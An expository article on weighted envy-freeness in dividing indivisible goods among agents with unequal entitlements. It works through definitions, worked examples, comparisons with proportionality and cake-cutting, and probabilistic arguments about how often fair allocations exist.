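# Weighted envy-freeness for indivisible goods: how unequal entitlements change which allocations are fair, and how often a fair one exists

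## What is a fair division of goods that cannot be split?

Weighted envy-freeness is a test of fairness for dividing goods among people, groups or organisations with claims of different sizes. It belongs to the theory of fair division, the study of how to share resources among parties who value them differently. Mathematicians and economists have worked on the subject since the 1940s. Computer scientists took it up in large numbers much later, and most of their recent work concerns goods that nobody can usefully split, such as a house, a car or an hour on a shared machine.

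Chakraborty, Igarashi and colleagues (2019) began the study of weighted envy-freeness for goods that cannot be split in *Weighted Envy-Freeness in Indivisible Item Allocation*. Their example is a facility that three investors paid for together. Alice put up 3/5 of the money, and Bob and Charlie put up 1/5 each. They now have to divide its use into hourly slots. Alice paid three times as much as Bob, so she has grounds for complaint if her slots are worth less than three times as much to her as Bob's.

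If the timetable has ten slots and all three investors find every hour equally useful, it is fair to give Alice six slots and each of the others two. With eleven slots, the exact shares are 6.6, 2.2 and 2.2, and giving everybody at least that much would take seven, three and three slots, or thirteen in total. Real timetables are harder to divide because some hours are more useful than others, so counting them is not enough. They are also easier because people want different hours, so a schedule that gives Alice the evenings and Bob the early mornings may leave both thinking that they got more than they paid for.

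### Agents, goods and bundles

The formal model has n agents, who may be people, groups or organisations, and a set M of m goods. A good is an item that no agent minds having, and it must go whole to one agent. The set of goods that an agent receives is her bundle. Each agent i has a valuation v_i, a function that assigns a non-negative number to every possible bundle and zero to the empty bundle.

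Most of the work in the field assumes that valuations are additive, so that a bundle is worth the sum of its goods:

v_i(S) = the sum of v_i(g) over all goods g in S.

If Alice values Monday evening at 5 and Tuesday evening at 3, she values the two together at 8. Assuming that values add up this way is restrictive, since two consecutive hours may be worth more to her than the same hours on separate days, and a second car is usually worth less than the first. Chakraborty and colleagues defend the assumption as a compromise between expressiveness and simplicity. It also lets an agent report only m numbers, one per good, instead of one for each of the 2^m possible bundles. No fairness test below compares Alice's values with Bob's, so Alice could multiply all of hers by a hundred without changing the result of any test.

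An allocation is a list of bundles (A_1, …, A_n) in which no good appears twice. It is complete if every good has an owner. If allocations did not have to be complete, a fair one would always exist, because the investors could lock the facility and use none of the slots. Everybody would then hold an empty bundle worth zero, and nobody would envy anybody. Both Chakraborty and colleagues and Suksompong, in *Weighted Fair Division of Indivisible Items*, a 2025 review of the field, allow incomplete allocations in their definitions, but the interesting question is whether a complete one can be fair.

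### Two standards for equal claims

Suppose for the moment that all agents have the same claim. The older of the two classical standards is proportionality, which goes back to a 1948 article by the Polish mathematician Hugo Steinhaus. Each of n agents should get at least 1/n of the total value, as she herself measures it:

v_i(A_i) ≥ v_i(M)/n for every agent i.

Steinhaus was thinking of a cake, the field's standard name for a resource that can be cut at any point. According to Segal-Halevi and Nitzan, he used a procedure devised by Stefan Banach and Bronisław Knaster to prove that a proportional division of a cake always exists.

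Envy-freeness asks each agent to look at the other bundles one by one. Nobody may value another agent's bundle above her own:

v_i(A_i) ≥ v_i(A_j) for every pair of agents i and j.

The physicist George Gamow and the mathematician Marvin Stern raised the idea in a 1958 book of puzzles, using the example of three people sharing out brandy. The economist Duncan Foley brought it into the study of resource allocation in 1967, and Hal Varian's article *Equity, Envy, and Efficiency* developed it in 1974.

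With additive valuations and a complete allocation, envy-freeness is the stronger demand. If agent i finds each of the n bundles worth no more than her own, then adding up all n inequalities gives n · v_i(A_i) ≥ v_i(M), which is proportionality. With two agents the implication also runs backwards, since an agent who has at least half of the total must think that the other has at most half. With three agents it does not. Amanatidis, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Division of Indivisible Goods*, give an example with four goods, which each agent values at 30 in total:

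| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 | Good 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 10 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Agent 2 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Agent 3 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

If agent 1 gets good 1, agent 2 gets goods 2 and 3, and agent 3 gets good 4, each agent values their own bundle at 10, a third of the total, so the allocation is proportional. But agent 1 values agent 2's bundle at 12, and so envies agent 2. Giving goods 2 and 3 to agent 1, good 4 to agent 2, and good 1 to agent 3 removes the envy. Agent 1 now values their own bundle at 12 and prefers no other, while agents 2 and 3 value all three bundles at 10.

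An envy-free allocation of indivisible goods does not always exist. If two agents both want a single good, whoever goes without it gets nothing, envies the owner, and falls short of half the total value, so no allocation is envy-free or proportional. Adding more goods does not always help. If all agents value one item more than everything else combined, any agent who doesn't get it will envy its owner, whatever she gets instead.

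A fair allocation can also fail to exist without such a dominant good. Amanatidis and colleagues describe an example with three agents and five goods. Agent 1 values the goods at 15, 3, 2, 2 and 6, agent 2 at 7, 5, 5, 5 and 7, and agent 3 at 20, 3, 3, 3 and 3. Agent 3 can reach a third of her total only with the first good or with all four of the others. If she takes the four, one of the other agents gets nothing. If she takes the first good, agent 1 needs at least three of the remaining four to reach a third of her own total, and agent 2 needs at least two, so they need five goods between them and only four are left. So no allocation is proportional, and therefore none is envy-free. Because the answer depends on the agents' values, it makes sense to ask how often a fair allocation exists, as well as whether one always does.

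### Where unequal claims come from

Equal treatment is the wrong starting point when people have unequal claims, as the investors and many others do. The plainest source of unequal claims is money paid. Another is kinship, since closer relatives usually have a greater right to an inheritance than distant ones. Countries have differing claims to humanitarian aid, and Chakraborty and colleagues also mention eligibility and merit. Theorists represent each agent's entitlement, the size of her claim, by a positive number w_i called her weight. Only the ratios between weights matter, so 3, 1 and 1 describe the investors as well as 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5 do. The theory takes the weights as given and publicly accepted. It does not address whether a daughter should count for twice as much as a niece, which the family, the will or the law must settle first.

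Weights can also come from group size, when each agent is a group of people. Chakraborty and colleagues cite work by Benabbou and colleagues in which the agents are the main ethnic groups of Singapore: Chinese, Malay and Indian. If a group's weight is its number of members, dividing the value of a bundle by the weight gives a value per head. Suppose a district of 3,000 people and a district of 1,000 share a stock of medical supplies. The larger district values its own supplies at 600 and the smaller district's at 150, which is 0.2 per resident against 0.15, so it does not envy the smaller one. Weighted envy-freeness makes this comparison for every pair of agents, whatever the weights represent, by dividing the value of each bundle by its owner's weight. The per-head reading requires a single valuation for the whole group, which some models of group fairness do not assume.

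Apportionment, the division of a parliament's seats among parties, is a familiar case much older than this literature. The seats are identical goods and the votes are the weights. Suksompong treats apportionment as the special case of weighted fair division in which all items are identical.

### What changes when the goods can be cut

If a resource is infinitely divisible, as land and time are, a weighted envy-free division exists for any weights and valuations, so unequal weights alone do not rule out a fair division. Chakraborty and colleagues credit this result to Jack Robertson and William Webb's 1998 book *Cake-Cutting Algorithms* and to Zeng (2000).

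If the goods are uniform, giving Alice three fifths of each good and Bob and Charlie one fifth each is fair. A cake whose parts appeal differently to different people needs more work, but there is a short argument when the weights are whole numbers. We can replace Alice with three clones who share her tastes, so that five agents have equal claims. Aziz and Mackenzie showed in 2016 that a finite procedure always finds an envy-free division among them. Each clone values her own piece at least as much as Bob's, so Alice values the three clones' pieces together at no less than three times Bob's piece, as her weight requires. Bob values each clone's piece no more than his own, so he values Alice's three pieces at no more than three times his.

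Cloning fails for irrational weights, which have no common denominator, but a theorem that Stromquist and Woodall published in 1985 covers them. As stated in *Consensus Division in an Arbitrary Ratio* (Goldberg and Li, 2022), 2n cuts are enough to split a line segment into two parts in any desired ratio, with all n agents agreeing on the ratio. The theorem can be used to cut off a part that everybody values at Alice's exact share of the whole, then applied again to what is left until every agent has a piece. All agents then value agent j's piece at exactly w_j/W of the cake, where W is the sum of the weights, so dividing by w_j gives 1/W for every piece. The same idea works for a collection of separate goods if some of them may be cut. *Consensus Halving for Sets of Items* (2020) gives an efficient method that splits them into k parts in any desired ratios, agreed on by all n agents, with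 at most (k − 1)n cuts. Three investors therefore need at most six cuts, however many goods there are.

Dividing goods fairly can be laborious when people have unequal weights. For two people, *Extensions of Cut-and-Choose Fair Division* (Robertson and Webb, 1997) gives a pleasant method based on the rule that one person cuts and the other chooses. It handles unequal shares, such as 3/8 of a cake for Ann and 5/8 for Ben.

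1. Ann cuts the cake into halves and Ben keeps the one he prefers.
2. Ben halves the remaining piece and Ann keeps the part she prefers.
3. Ann halves what is left, Ben chooses, and Ann takes the last bit.

Ben has at least 1/2 + 1/8 by his own measure and Ann at least 1/4 + 1/8 by hers. The method ends only if the shares are fractions whose denominators are powers of two. With shares of 1/3 and 2/3 it never ends, although Robertson and Webb have a modified version that handles all whole-number ratios. For many agents, the procedure in their later book always ends, but no limit on the number of steps is known in advance. Zeng's procedures for unequal ratios leave some envy, which the designer can make as small as she likes. A weighted envy-free division can be hard to find, but one always exists when the goods can be cut, so when no weighted envy-free allocation exists, the cause is that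 the goods cannot be cut.

Even with a cake, unequal shares can require more cuts than equal ones. For equal shares, n − 1 cuts always give a proportional division. A knife slides along the cake until somebody thinks the part behind it is worth 1/n, she takes that part, and the others repeat the process. Segal-Halevi (2018), in *Cake-Cutting with Different Entitlements*, shows that unequal shares may need 2n − 2. Suppose one of two people is entitled to 55 per cent and values only the two ends of the cake, equally, while the other values only the middle. The first person needs some of both ends, and a single piece reaching from one to the other would include the whole middle, so one cut is not enough. Crew, Narayanan and Sprikl (2019), in *Disproportionate division*, proved that 3n − 4 cuts always suffice and conjectured that 2n − 2 do. For ten people, that puts the worst case between 18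 and 26 cuts, against nine for equal shares, and *Using the KKM theorem* (2024) still listed the exact number as an open problem. The number of cuts matters because heirs can do little with an estate that reaches them as scattered strips of land. These bounds are only for weighted proportionality, which for three or more agents is weaker than weighted envy-freeness.

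## How does weighted envy-freeness judge an allocation?

An allocation is weighted envy-free if, for every pair of agents i and j,

v_i(A_i)/w_i ≥ v_i(A_j)/w_j.

Both values in this inequality are agent i's own valuations, so j's opinion of j's bundle does not affect whether i envies j. Chakraborty and colleagues' definition is still the standard one. Teh (2026), in *Weighted Fair Division of Indivisible Mixed Manna*, which studies goods and unwelcome tasks together, describes it as a comparison of value "per unit entitlement".

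Multiplying both sides by w_i gives a form that is often easier to use:

v_i(A_i) ≥ (w_i/w_j) · v_i(A_j).

Suksompong illustrates weighted envy-freeness with three agents whose weights are 1, 2 and 4. Agent 1 must value her bundle at least half as much as agent 2's, while agent 2 must value his at least twice as much as agent 1's. Agent 3 must value her bundle at least four times as much as agent 1's and at least twice as much as agent 2's. Each pair of agents produces two conditions, one in each direction, so an allocation among n agents must meet n(n − 1) conditions.

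The second form contains the weights only as the ratio w_i/w_j, so their scale does not matter. If all weights are equal, every ratio is 1 and the test is ordinary envy-freeness.

The weights can be irrational, which is one reason Chakraborty and colleagues chose this definition. They mention an alternative: if agent j has twice the weight of agent i, it must be possible to split j's bundle into two parts, neither of which i values above her own bundle. This test is stricter when goods are indivisible. If i values her own bundle at 1 and j holds a single good that i values at 2, i has no weighted envy, but the allocation fails the alternative test because one part must contain the whole good. It is also unclear how to split a bundle when one weight is √2 times the other.

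### The amount of weighted envy

Chakraborty and colleagues also measure how far an allocation is from passing. The weighted envy of agent i towards agent j is

max(0, v_i(A_j)/w_j − v_i(A_i)/w_i).

Agent i's weighted envy towards another agent is the gap between the two sides of the inequality if i comes off worse, and zero otherwise. An allocation is weighted envy-free exactly when no agent has positive weighted envy towards any other. In *Weighted Fairness Notions for Indivisible Items Revisited*, Chakraborty, Segal-Halevi and Suksompong (2021) later defined weaker fairness standards that cap this envy instead of requiring it to be zero.

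In the shared facility example, there are eleven equally useful slots, and Alice, Bob and Charlie have weights of 3, 1 and 1. If Alice gets seven slots and Bob and Charlie get two each, Alice has 7/3 of a slot per unit of weight and the others have 2. Bob and Charlie each have weighted envy of 1/3 towards Alice, and she has none towards them. If Alice gets six slots, Bob three and Charlie two, Bob has 3 slots per unit of weight and the others have 2, so Alice and Charlie each have weighted envy of 1 towards Bob.

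Alice and Charlie have the same amount of envy, but Alice would need three extra slots to be satisfied and Charlie only one, because dividing by Alice's weight makes each of her slots count for a third as much. Taking one slot away from Bob would satisfy both. In general, if agent i envies agent j by an amount e, the envy disappears when i's bundle gains w_i · e in value or j's bundle loses w_j · e, as i values them.

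The amount of weighted envy depends on the scales used for values and weights. If Charlie multiplies all his values by ten, his weighted envy grows tenfold, although his preferences stay the same. If everybody's weight doubles, every amount halves. So it makes little sense to say that Charlie envies Bob more than Alice does unless Charlie and Alice measure value on a common scale. Weighted envy-freeness depends only on whether each amount is zero, and rescaling doesn't change that.

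### Three goods, two people and eight allocations

Ann and Ben are dividing three goods, A, B and C. Ann values them at 6, 3 and 1, and Ben at 4, 4 and 2, so each person's values add up to 10. Each good can go to either person, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 complete allocations. The table lists all eight, with the value each person puts on both bundles. The last three columns show who has weighted envy under three choices of weights (Ann's weight comes first).

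| Ann gets | Ben gets | Ann's value for her bundle and his | Ben's value for his bundle and hers | Weights 1 and 1 | Weights 1 and 2 | Weights 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | nothing | 10 and 0 | 0 and 10 | Ben | Ben | Ben |
| A, B | C | 9 and 1 | 2 and 8 | Ben | Ben | Ben |
| A, C | B | 7 and 3 | 4 and 6 | Ben | Ben | **nobody** |
| A | B, C | 6 and 4 | 6 and 4 | **nobody** | Ben | Ann |
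| B, C | A | 4 and 6 | 4 and 6 | both | Ben | Ann |
| B | A, C | 3 and 7 | 6 and 4 | Ann | both | Ann |
| C | A, B | 1 and 9 | 8 and 2 | Ann | Ann | Ann |
| nothing | A, B, C | 0 and 10 | 10 and 0 | Ann | Ann | Ann |

With equal weights, the only envy-free allocation gives A to Ann and both B and C to Ben. Each then has 6 of their own 10 points.

Now let Ben's weight be twice Ann's. Ben compares half the value of his own bundle with the full value of hers, so B and C are no longer enough for him, because half their value is 3 and he values A at 4. He needs at least two thirds of his total value, which he gets only from A and B together or from all three goods. Ann is then left with C or nothing, which is less than even her smaller weight entitles her to, so no allocation is weighted envy-free.

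If Ann's weight is 2 and Ben's is 1, Ann has weighted envy under the old allocation, because her 6 points count as 3 and Ben's bundle counts as 4. Moving good C from Ben to Ann removes her envy. She now has 7 points, or 3.5 per unit of weight, and values Ben's bundle at 3. Ben has only good B, which he values at 4. He values Ann's bundle at 6, or 3 per unit of her weight, so he has no weighted envy. He does have ordinary envy, because he values Ann's bundle more than his own.

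So with weights of 2 and 1, the only weighted envy-free allocation differs from the only envy-free one, and neither property implies the other. Most of the standards that researchers have proposed as substitutes for envy-freeness are deliberately looser, so every envy-free allocation still meets them. Liu and Xiao (2025), in *Weighted Envy-Freeness Revisited*, illustrate the difference with two identical goods and weights of 1 and 2. Giving one good to each agent is envy-free, but the agent with weight 2 then has half a good per unit of weight, while the other has a whole one. Giving both goods to one agent leaves the other with nothing, so no allocation is weighted envy-free.

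Researchers who write that weights shrink the chance of a fair division mean that fewer problems have a weighted envy-free allocation than have an envy-free one, usually because heavy agents need more extra goods than light agents can spare. They cannot mean that weights only rule out allocations, because in Ann and Ben's case changing the weights makes the only fair allocation unfair and a different one fair.

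Weighted envy-freeness is most restrictive when agents have identical tastes. If i and j have the same valuation, then i's condition towards j and j's condition towards i are opposite inequalities between the same two numbers. Both can hold only if the numbers are equal, so the value of each bundle must be exactly proportional to its owner's weight. Liu and Xiao apply this to identical goods, where agent i must get exactly m · w_i/W of the m goods, so a fair allocation exists only if that is a whole number for every agent. The facility's eleven equal slots therefore have no weighted envy-free division.

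### One condition tightens and the other loosens

Weighted envy-freeness is harder to satisfy than ordinary envy-freeness for the heavier agent in a pair and easier for the lighter one, so it is misleading to call it the stricter test. Suppose the heavier agent has weight r and the lighter has weight 1. The heavier agent must value her bundle at least r times as much as his, whereas with equal weights she would only have to value it at least as much. The lighter agent must value his bundle at least 1/r times as much as hers.

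The table shows both effects. With equal weights, Ann and Ben are each content with four of the eight allocations. When Ann's weight is 2 and Ben's is 1, Ann is content with three and Ben with six. When the weights are swapped, Ann is content with five and Ben with two. A fair allocation exists if both people are content with the same allocation. There is one such allocation in the first unequal case and none in the second, so being content with more allocations does not always make up for the other person being content with fewer.

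With more agents, the same thing happens within each pair. Alice, Bob and Charlie have six conditions between them. With weights of 3, 1 and 1, Alice's two conditions become three times as demanding, and Bob's and Charlie's conditions towards her become three times as lenient. Bob's and Charlie's conditions towards each other don't change, because their weights are equal. If all the weights differ, half of the conditions are tighter than in ordinary envy-freeness and half are looser.

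Weighting loosens an agent's comparison with anyone of greater weight, which can make a division possible where equal treatment could not. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted Envy-Freeness in House Allocation*, study the case in which each agent receives exactly one house and weights may represent family size. They treat every combination of a house and an owner as a separate virtual house. To agent i, house h is worth v_i(h)/w_j if agent j owns it, so a house that a family values at 12 counts as 6 if a couple owns it and 3 if a family of four does. An agent has no weighted envy if she values no other agent's virtual house above her own.

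Suppose a household of six values a large house at 10 and a small one at 2, while a couple values them at 10 and 5. If the households have equal claims, whoever gets the small house envies the other, so no division is fair. If each household is instead weighted by its size, giving the large house to the six is fair. The six get 10/6, or about 1.67 per head, and value the couple's house at 2/2 = 1 per head. The couple get 5/2 = 2.5 per head and value the six's house at 10/6 per head. Neither household has weighted envy, although the couple would still prefer the large house.

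### Weighted proportionality

An agent can also compare her bundle with the whole collection of goods and ignore how the others have divided the rest. An allocation is weighted proportional if

v_i(A_i) ≥ (w_i/W) · v_i(M) for every agent i,

where W is the sum of all weights. In the facility, Alice must get at least 3/5 of the total value as she sees it, and Bob and Charlie at least 1/5 each as they see it. Manurangsi, Suksompong and Yokoyama (2025), in *Asymptotic Analysis of Weighted Fair Division*, use weights of 1, 3 and 6 to contrast the two standards. Under weighted proportionality, the first agent must have at least a tenth of her total value. Under weighted envy-freeness, the second agent must not value the third agent's bundle at more than twice his own.

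Every complete allocation that is weighted envy-free is also weighted proportional. To prove it, fix an agent i and rewrite her condition towards each agent j as

v_i(A_j) ≤ (w_j/w_i) · v_i(A_i).

For j = i this is true with equality. Now add up the inequalities for all n agents. On the left, the values of all the bundles add up to v_i(M), because valuations are additive and every good has an owner. On the right, the weights w_j add up to W. The result is

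v_i(M) ≤ (W/w_i) · v_i(A_i),

and multiplying both sides by w_i/W gives weighted proportionality. Completeness is essential here, since empty bundles leave nobody with weighted envy and nobody with a proportional share. Additivity is more than the proof needs. It is enough that nobody values the whole collection above the sum of the separate bundles.

With two agents, an allocation that gives each a proportional share is also weighted envy-free, so it is enough to check the shares. Suppose agent 1 has at least the fraction w_1/(w_1 + w_2) of her total value. Then agent 2's bundle is worth at most the remaining fraction w_2/(w_1 + w_2) to her. Dividing each bundle's value to her by its owner's weight gives at least v_1(M)/(w_1 + w_2) for her own bundle and at most the same number for agent 2's, so she has no weighted envy. The same argument applies to agent 2.

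For Ann and Ben, this shortcut settles the matter for every possible pair of weights. Ann needs a fraction of her 10 points equal to her share of the total weight, and Ben needs the remaining fraction of his. Three of the eight allocations pass for some range of weights:

- Ann takes A, and Ben takes B and C, if Ann's share of the weight is between 40 and 60 per cent.
- Ann takes A and C, and Ben takes B, if her share is between 60 and 70 per cent.
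- Ann takes A and B, and Ben takes C, if her share is between 80 and 90 per cent.

No other allocation passes for any positive weights. The number of fair allocations rises and falls as the weights move apart. With weights of 3 and 2, Ann's share is exactly 60 per cent and two allocations pass, one more than with equal weights. With 2 and 1, one passes. With 3 and 1, her share is 75 per cent, which falls in a gap where none pass. With 4 and 1, her share is 80 per cent and a fair allocation exists again. Once her share exceeds 90 per cent, only all three goods would satisfy her, and Ben would have nothing.

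With three or more agents, a weighted proportional allocation can fail to be weighted envy-free. Suppose the facility has ten slots, which Alice and Bob value at 1 each. Charlie values the noon slot at 3 and every other slot at 1. Alice gets six slots, Bob gets three, and Charlie gets only the noon slot. Alice has 6/10 of her total value, Bob has 3/10 of his and Charlie has 3/12 of his, so all three have at least the share that their weights require. But by Alice's valuation, she has 2 per unit of weight and Bob has 3, so her weighted envy towards him is 1. She still has her proportional share because Charlie's single slot is worth so little to her that it offsets Bob's excess in the total, but weighted envy-freeness compares her with Bob alone.

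### Weighted envy is not always a wish to swap

Ordinary envy-freeness uses envy in its everyday sense, so an agent envies another if and only if she would gain by swapping bundles with him. Weighted envy does not follow this rule, as a small example from Chakraborty and colleagues shows. Two agents with weights 3 and 1 share three identical goods, each worth 1 to both of them. The heavy agent holds two goods and the light agent holds one. The heavy agent has 2/3 of a good per unit of weight and the light agent has 1, so the heavy agent has weighted envy of 1/3. If they swapped, the heavy agent would have only one good, and her weighted envy would grow to 5/3. The light agent has no weighted envy but would gain a good from the swap.

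The heavy agent envies the light agent because its own bundle is smaller relative to its entitlement. It is entitled to three quarters of the three goods, which is 2.25, but has only two. If it also received the third good, the light agent would have nothing and would envy the heavy agent. Since 2.25 is not a whole number, no division of the three goods is weighted envy-free.

Agent i has weighted envy towards agent j when she values j's bundle at more than w_j/w_i times her own. If j has the larger weight, this ratio is greater than 1, so whenever i has weighted envy towards j, she would also gain by swapping bundles. If j has the smaller weight, the ratio is less than 1 and the implication reverses. Agent i then has weighted envy whenever she would gain by swapping, but she may also have it when she wouldn't want to swap.

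This difference matters in practice because a well-known method for agents with equal claims depends on swapping bundles. When several agents envy each other in a circle, each takes the bundle of the agent she envies, and everyone in the circle is better off. With unequal weights, an agent with a large weight may have to swap her bundle for one she values less. Chakraborty and colleagues found that the method can then fail with only two agents, even by weaker standards than weighted envy-freeness.

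## Why do unequal weights usually leave fewer fair allocations?

Unequal weights tighten the heavier agent's condition in each pair and loosen the lighter one's. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest that the tightening usually matters more, because the goods that lighter agents can give up do not make up for the extra goods that heavier agents need. Small cases, which can be checked by hand, mostly fit this explanation, but there are exceptions.

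### Identical goods

Liu and Xiao give a condition for a fair allocation of m identical goods: every agent's share, m · w_i/W, must be a whole number, where W is the sum of the weights. If the weights are whole numbers without a common factor, such as 1, 2 and 3, a fair allocation exists if and only if W divides m.

If W divides m, then m/W is whole, and so is each agent i's share, w_i · m/W. Conversely, suppose that every share m · w_i/W is whole. Because the weights have no common factor, we can add and subtract whole multiples of them to get 1. With weights of 3 and 5, for example, 2 · 3 − 5 = 1. Adding and subtracting the same multiples of the shares gives m/W, so m/W is whole and W divides m.

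Equal weights can all be set to 1, so W equals n and the number of goods must be a multiple of n. Unequal whole-number weights without a common factor add up to more than n, so only one number of goods in every W works, compared with one in every n for equal weights. Three agents with weights 1, 2 and 3 need a multiple of six goods, while three with equal weights need a multiple of three. The investors in the shared facility, with weights 3, 1 and 1, need a multiple of five slots.

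The sum W replaces n because each weight can be treated as a number of people. Households of one, two and three members need six equal lots if each person gets one, but only three if each household gets one.

When the goods are identical, the size of the gap between the weights matters less than whether their ratio reduces to small whole numbers. Two districts with 3,000 and 1,000 residents have weights that reduce to 3 and 1, so they can divide identical crates fairly whenever the number of crates is a multiple of four. If one more person moves into the larger district, the weights become 3,001 and 1,000, and the smallest number of crates they can divide fairly is 4,001. If the ratio of two weights is irrational, no number of identical goods can be divided fairly.

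W is not always a multiple of n, so a fair allocation sometimes exists for unequal weights but not for equal ones. Suppose two agents divide identical goods. With two or four goods, a fair allocation exists for equal weights but not for weights of 1 and 2. With three goods, one exists only for weights of 1 and 2, because the lighter agent can take one good and the heavier agent two. With six goods, one exists for both pairs of weights, and with one or five goods, for neither. This pattern repeats every six goods, so out of every six consecutive numbers of goods, three allow a fair allocation for equal weights and two for weights of 1 and 2.

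Identical goods are an extreme case, since agents with different tastes can often trade away a small mismatch. But divisibility still matters when tastes differ. In *When Do Envy-Free Allocations Exist?*, Manurangsi and Suksompong (2018) proved that with equal weights and random values, two goods per agent are enough to make an envy-free allocation likely in a large group if the number of agents, n, divides the number of goods. If there is a remainder that is not close to 0 or n, even many more goods per agent may not be enough.

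### There are fewer ways to divide goods unevenly

Suppose now that the agents' tastes differ but no good is worth vastly more than the others. The value an agent receives then depends largely on how many goods she receives, so most fair allocations give out goods roughly in proportion to the weights. If three agents share six goods, this means two each when the weights are equal, and one, two and three when the weights are 1, 2 and 3.

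The even split allows more allocations. The first of the equal agents can receive any of 15 pairs from the six goods, and the second any of 6 pairs from the remaining four, which leaves one pair for the third. That makes 15 × 6 = 90 allocations. For the uneven split, the lightest agent can receive any of 6 goods and the next any of 10 pairs from the remaining five, which makes 6 × 10 = 60 allocations.

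In general, the number of ways to divide m goods into bundles of sizes m_1, …, m_n is

m!/(m_1! · m_2! · … · m_n!),

where m! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to m. Moving one good from a bundle of size a to a bundle of size b multiplies this number by a/(b + 1). The factor is greater than 1 whenever the first bundle has at least two more goods than the second, so evening out the bundle sizes always increases the count. Moving a good from the bundle of three to the bundle of one, for instance, multiplies 60 by 3/2 and gives 90.

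The difference grows with the number of goods:

| Goods | Even split among three agents | Split in the ratio 1 : 2 : 3 | Second as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 90 | 60 | 67% |
| 12 | 34,650 | 13,860 | 40% |
| 18 | 17,153,136 | 4,084,080 | 24% |

The drop in the number of fair allocations grows with the gap between the weights. Two equal agents can split six goods three and three in 20 ways. With weights of 1 and 2, there are 15 ways to give the lighter agent two goods and the heavier four. With weights of 1 and 5, there are 6 ways to give them one and five.

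These counts are of candidates for a fair allocation, so unequal weights could still leave more fair allocations if each uneven candidate were more likely to be fair than each even one.

### No allocation can do better than an even split between equals

The chance that a particular allocation is fair has an upper bound that is the same for all weights. Suppose every agent's value for every good is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, so that exact ties have probability zero. Fix an allocation before drawing the values. For any agent, let p_i be the chance that bundle i has the highest value per unit of its owner's weight among the n bundles.

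The numbers p_1, …, p_n are the same for every agent, because all agents draw their values from the same distribution. They add up to 1, since exactly one bundle comes out best. The allocation is weighted envy-free when agent 1 finds bundle 1 the best, agent 2 finds bundle 2 the best, and so on. These events are independent, so

the chance that the allocation is weighted envy-free = p_1 · p_2 · … · p_n.

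If n non-negative numbers add up to 1, their product is largest when they are all equal to 1/n. So a given allocation has at most a 1/n^n probability of being weighted envy-free, which is 1/4 for two agents, 1/27 for three and 1/256 for four. When agents have equal weights, allocations that give them all the same number of goods reach this maximum, because each agent is equally likely to value any of the bundles most.

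Gölz, Igarashi and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Allocation of Indivisible Goods with Variable Groups*, use the same probabilities p_i in a related problem without weights. An organiser divides n people into k groups of equal size and gives each group a bundle, so she can place people with the bundles they like. When every bundle has the same number of goods, each has a 1/k chance of being a person's favourite. If k does not divide the number of goods m, every allocation contains a bundle whose chance is below 1/k by at least a constant divided by k²√m. This guaranteed shortfall shrinks as goods are added but never reaches zero.

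With unequal weights, the p_i can differ even when the goods divide in exact proportion to the weights. Take weights of 1, 2 and 3, bundles of one, two and three goods, and values spread uniformly between 0 and 1. Every bundle has the same expected value per unit of weight, 1/2, but a single good is worth close to 0 or close to 1 much more often than the average of three goods is. The smallest bundle therefore has the best chance of having the highest value per unit of weight, about 0.39, against 0.31 for the middle bundle and 0.29 for the largest. The product of the p_i is about 0.0361, a little below the maximum of 1/27, or 0.0370. As the bundles grow in the same proportions, the product approaches about 0.0366.

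So when the goods can be divided exactly in proportion to the weights, each proportional allocation is almost as likely to be fair as an even split among agents with equal weights. Most of the drop in fair allocations in this example comes from having 60 proportional allocations instead of 90 even splits.

The expected number of fair allocations, meaning the average over many random draws of the values, is the number of allocations times the chance that each is fair. It is 90/27, or about 3.3, for the 90 even splits between equal agents, and at most 60/27, or about 2.2, for the 60 splits in the ratio 1:2:3. Other splits add to both totals. For example, two equal agents can be content with bundles of different sizes if one of them values a single good very highly.

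With twelve goods, the same calculation gives about 1,283 for the even splits and at most 513 for the others. Both numbers are large, which is consistent with a theorem of Manurangsi and colleagues that a fair allocation becomes likely once there are enough goods, provided the weight ratio stays bounded.

### What the expected number can and cannot tell us

The chance that at least one fair allocation exists cannot exceed the expected number of them, a limit that is useful only when the expected number is below 1. An expected number of 3.3 does not guarantee a fair allocation, because some draws of the values may allow a dozen and others none.

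When three agents share three goods, each must get exactly one good in any fair allocation, since an agent with nothing would envy somebody. That leaves only 6 allocations, each of which is fair with a probability of at most 1/27, whatever the weights. The chance that a fair allocation exists is therefore at most 6/27, or about 22 per cent.

Manurangsi and Suksompong apply the same reasoning to large groups with equal weights. For example, 100 agents might share 150 goods, with half the agents getting one good each and the other half getting two, and with values again uniform between 0 and 1. An agent with one good values it at 1 at most, so she can avoid envy only if she values each of the 50 larger bundles at 1 or less. The chance of this is at most 3/4 for each bundle, since there is a 1/4 chance that both goods are worth more than 1/2 and so total more than 1. The 50 agents with one good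 make 50 × 50 = 2,500 independent comparisons, so any one allocation of this kind is envy-free with a probability below 10⁻³¹². There are at most 100¹⁵⁰ = 10³⁰⁰ such allocations, so the expected number of envy-free ones is below 10⁻¹². The full proof also covers allocations that divide the goods less evenly.

Gölz and colleagues warn that an expected number of fair allocations far above 1 does not make it likely that one exists. Two allocations that differ in only a few goods tend to be fair for the same draws of the values, so fair allocations can come in clusters. To prove existence, they had to select allocations that differ from each other in many goods and show that whether one is fair hardly affects the chance that another is.

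Since the expected number cannot settle how much unequal weights matter, the best check is a case small enough to work out exactly.

### Two goods

Ann and Ben are sharing two goods. Ann's weight is r times Ben's, with r at least 1, and each person's value for each good is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A fair allocation must give them one good each, because a person with nothing would envy the other.

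Ann is content with a good only if she values it at least r times as much as the other. If she values the first good at x, the second must be worth at most x/r to her, which has probability x/r. The average of x is 1/2, so she is content with the first good with probability 1/(2r). The same holds for the second good. She can be content with both only if r is 1 and she values them equally, so the chance that she is content with at least one is 1/(2r) + 1/(2r) = 1/r.

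Ben must then accept the good that Ann leaves. He objects only if he values her good more than r times as much as his own, which has probability 1/(2r). Ben's values are independent of Ann's, so a weighted envy-free allocation exists with probability

(1/r) · (1 − 1/(2r)).

This is 0.5 when the weights are equal, 0.375 when r = 2 and 0.095 when r = 10. It cannot exceed 0.5, because there are only two possible allocations and each is fair with probability at most 1/4.

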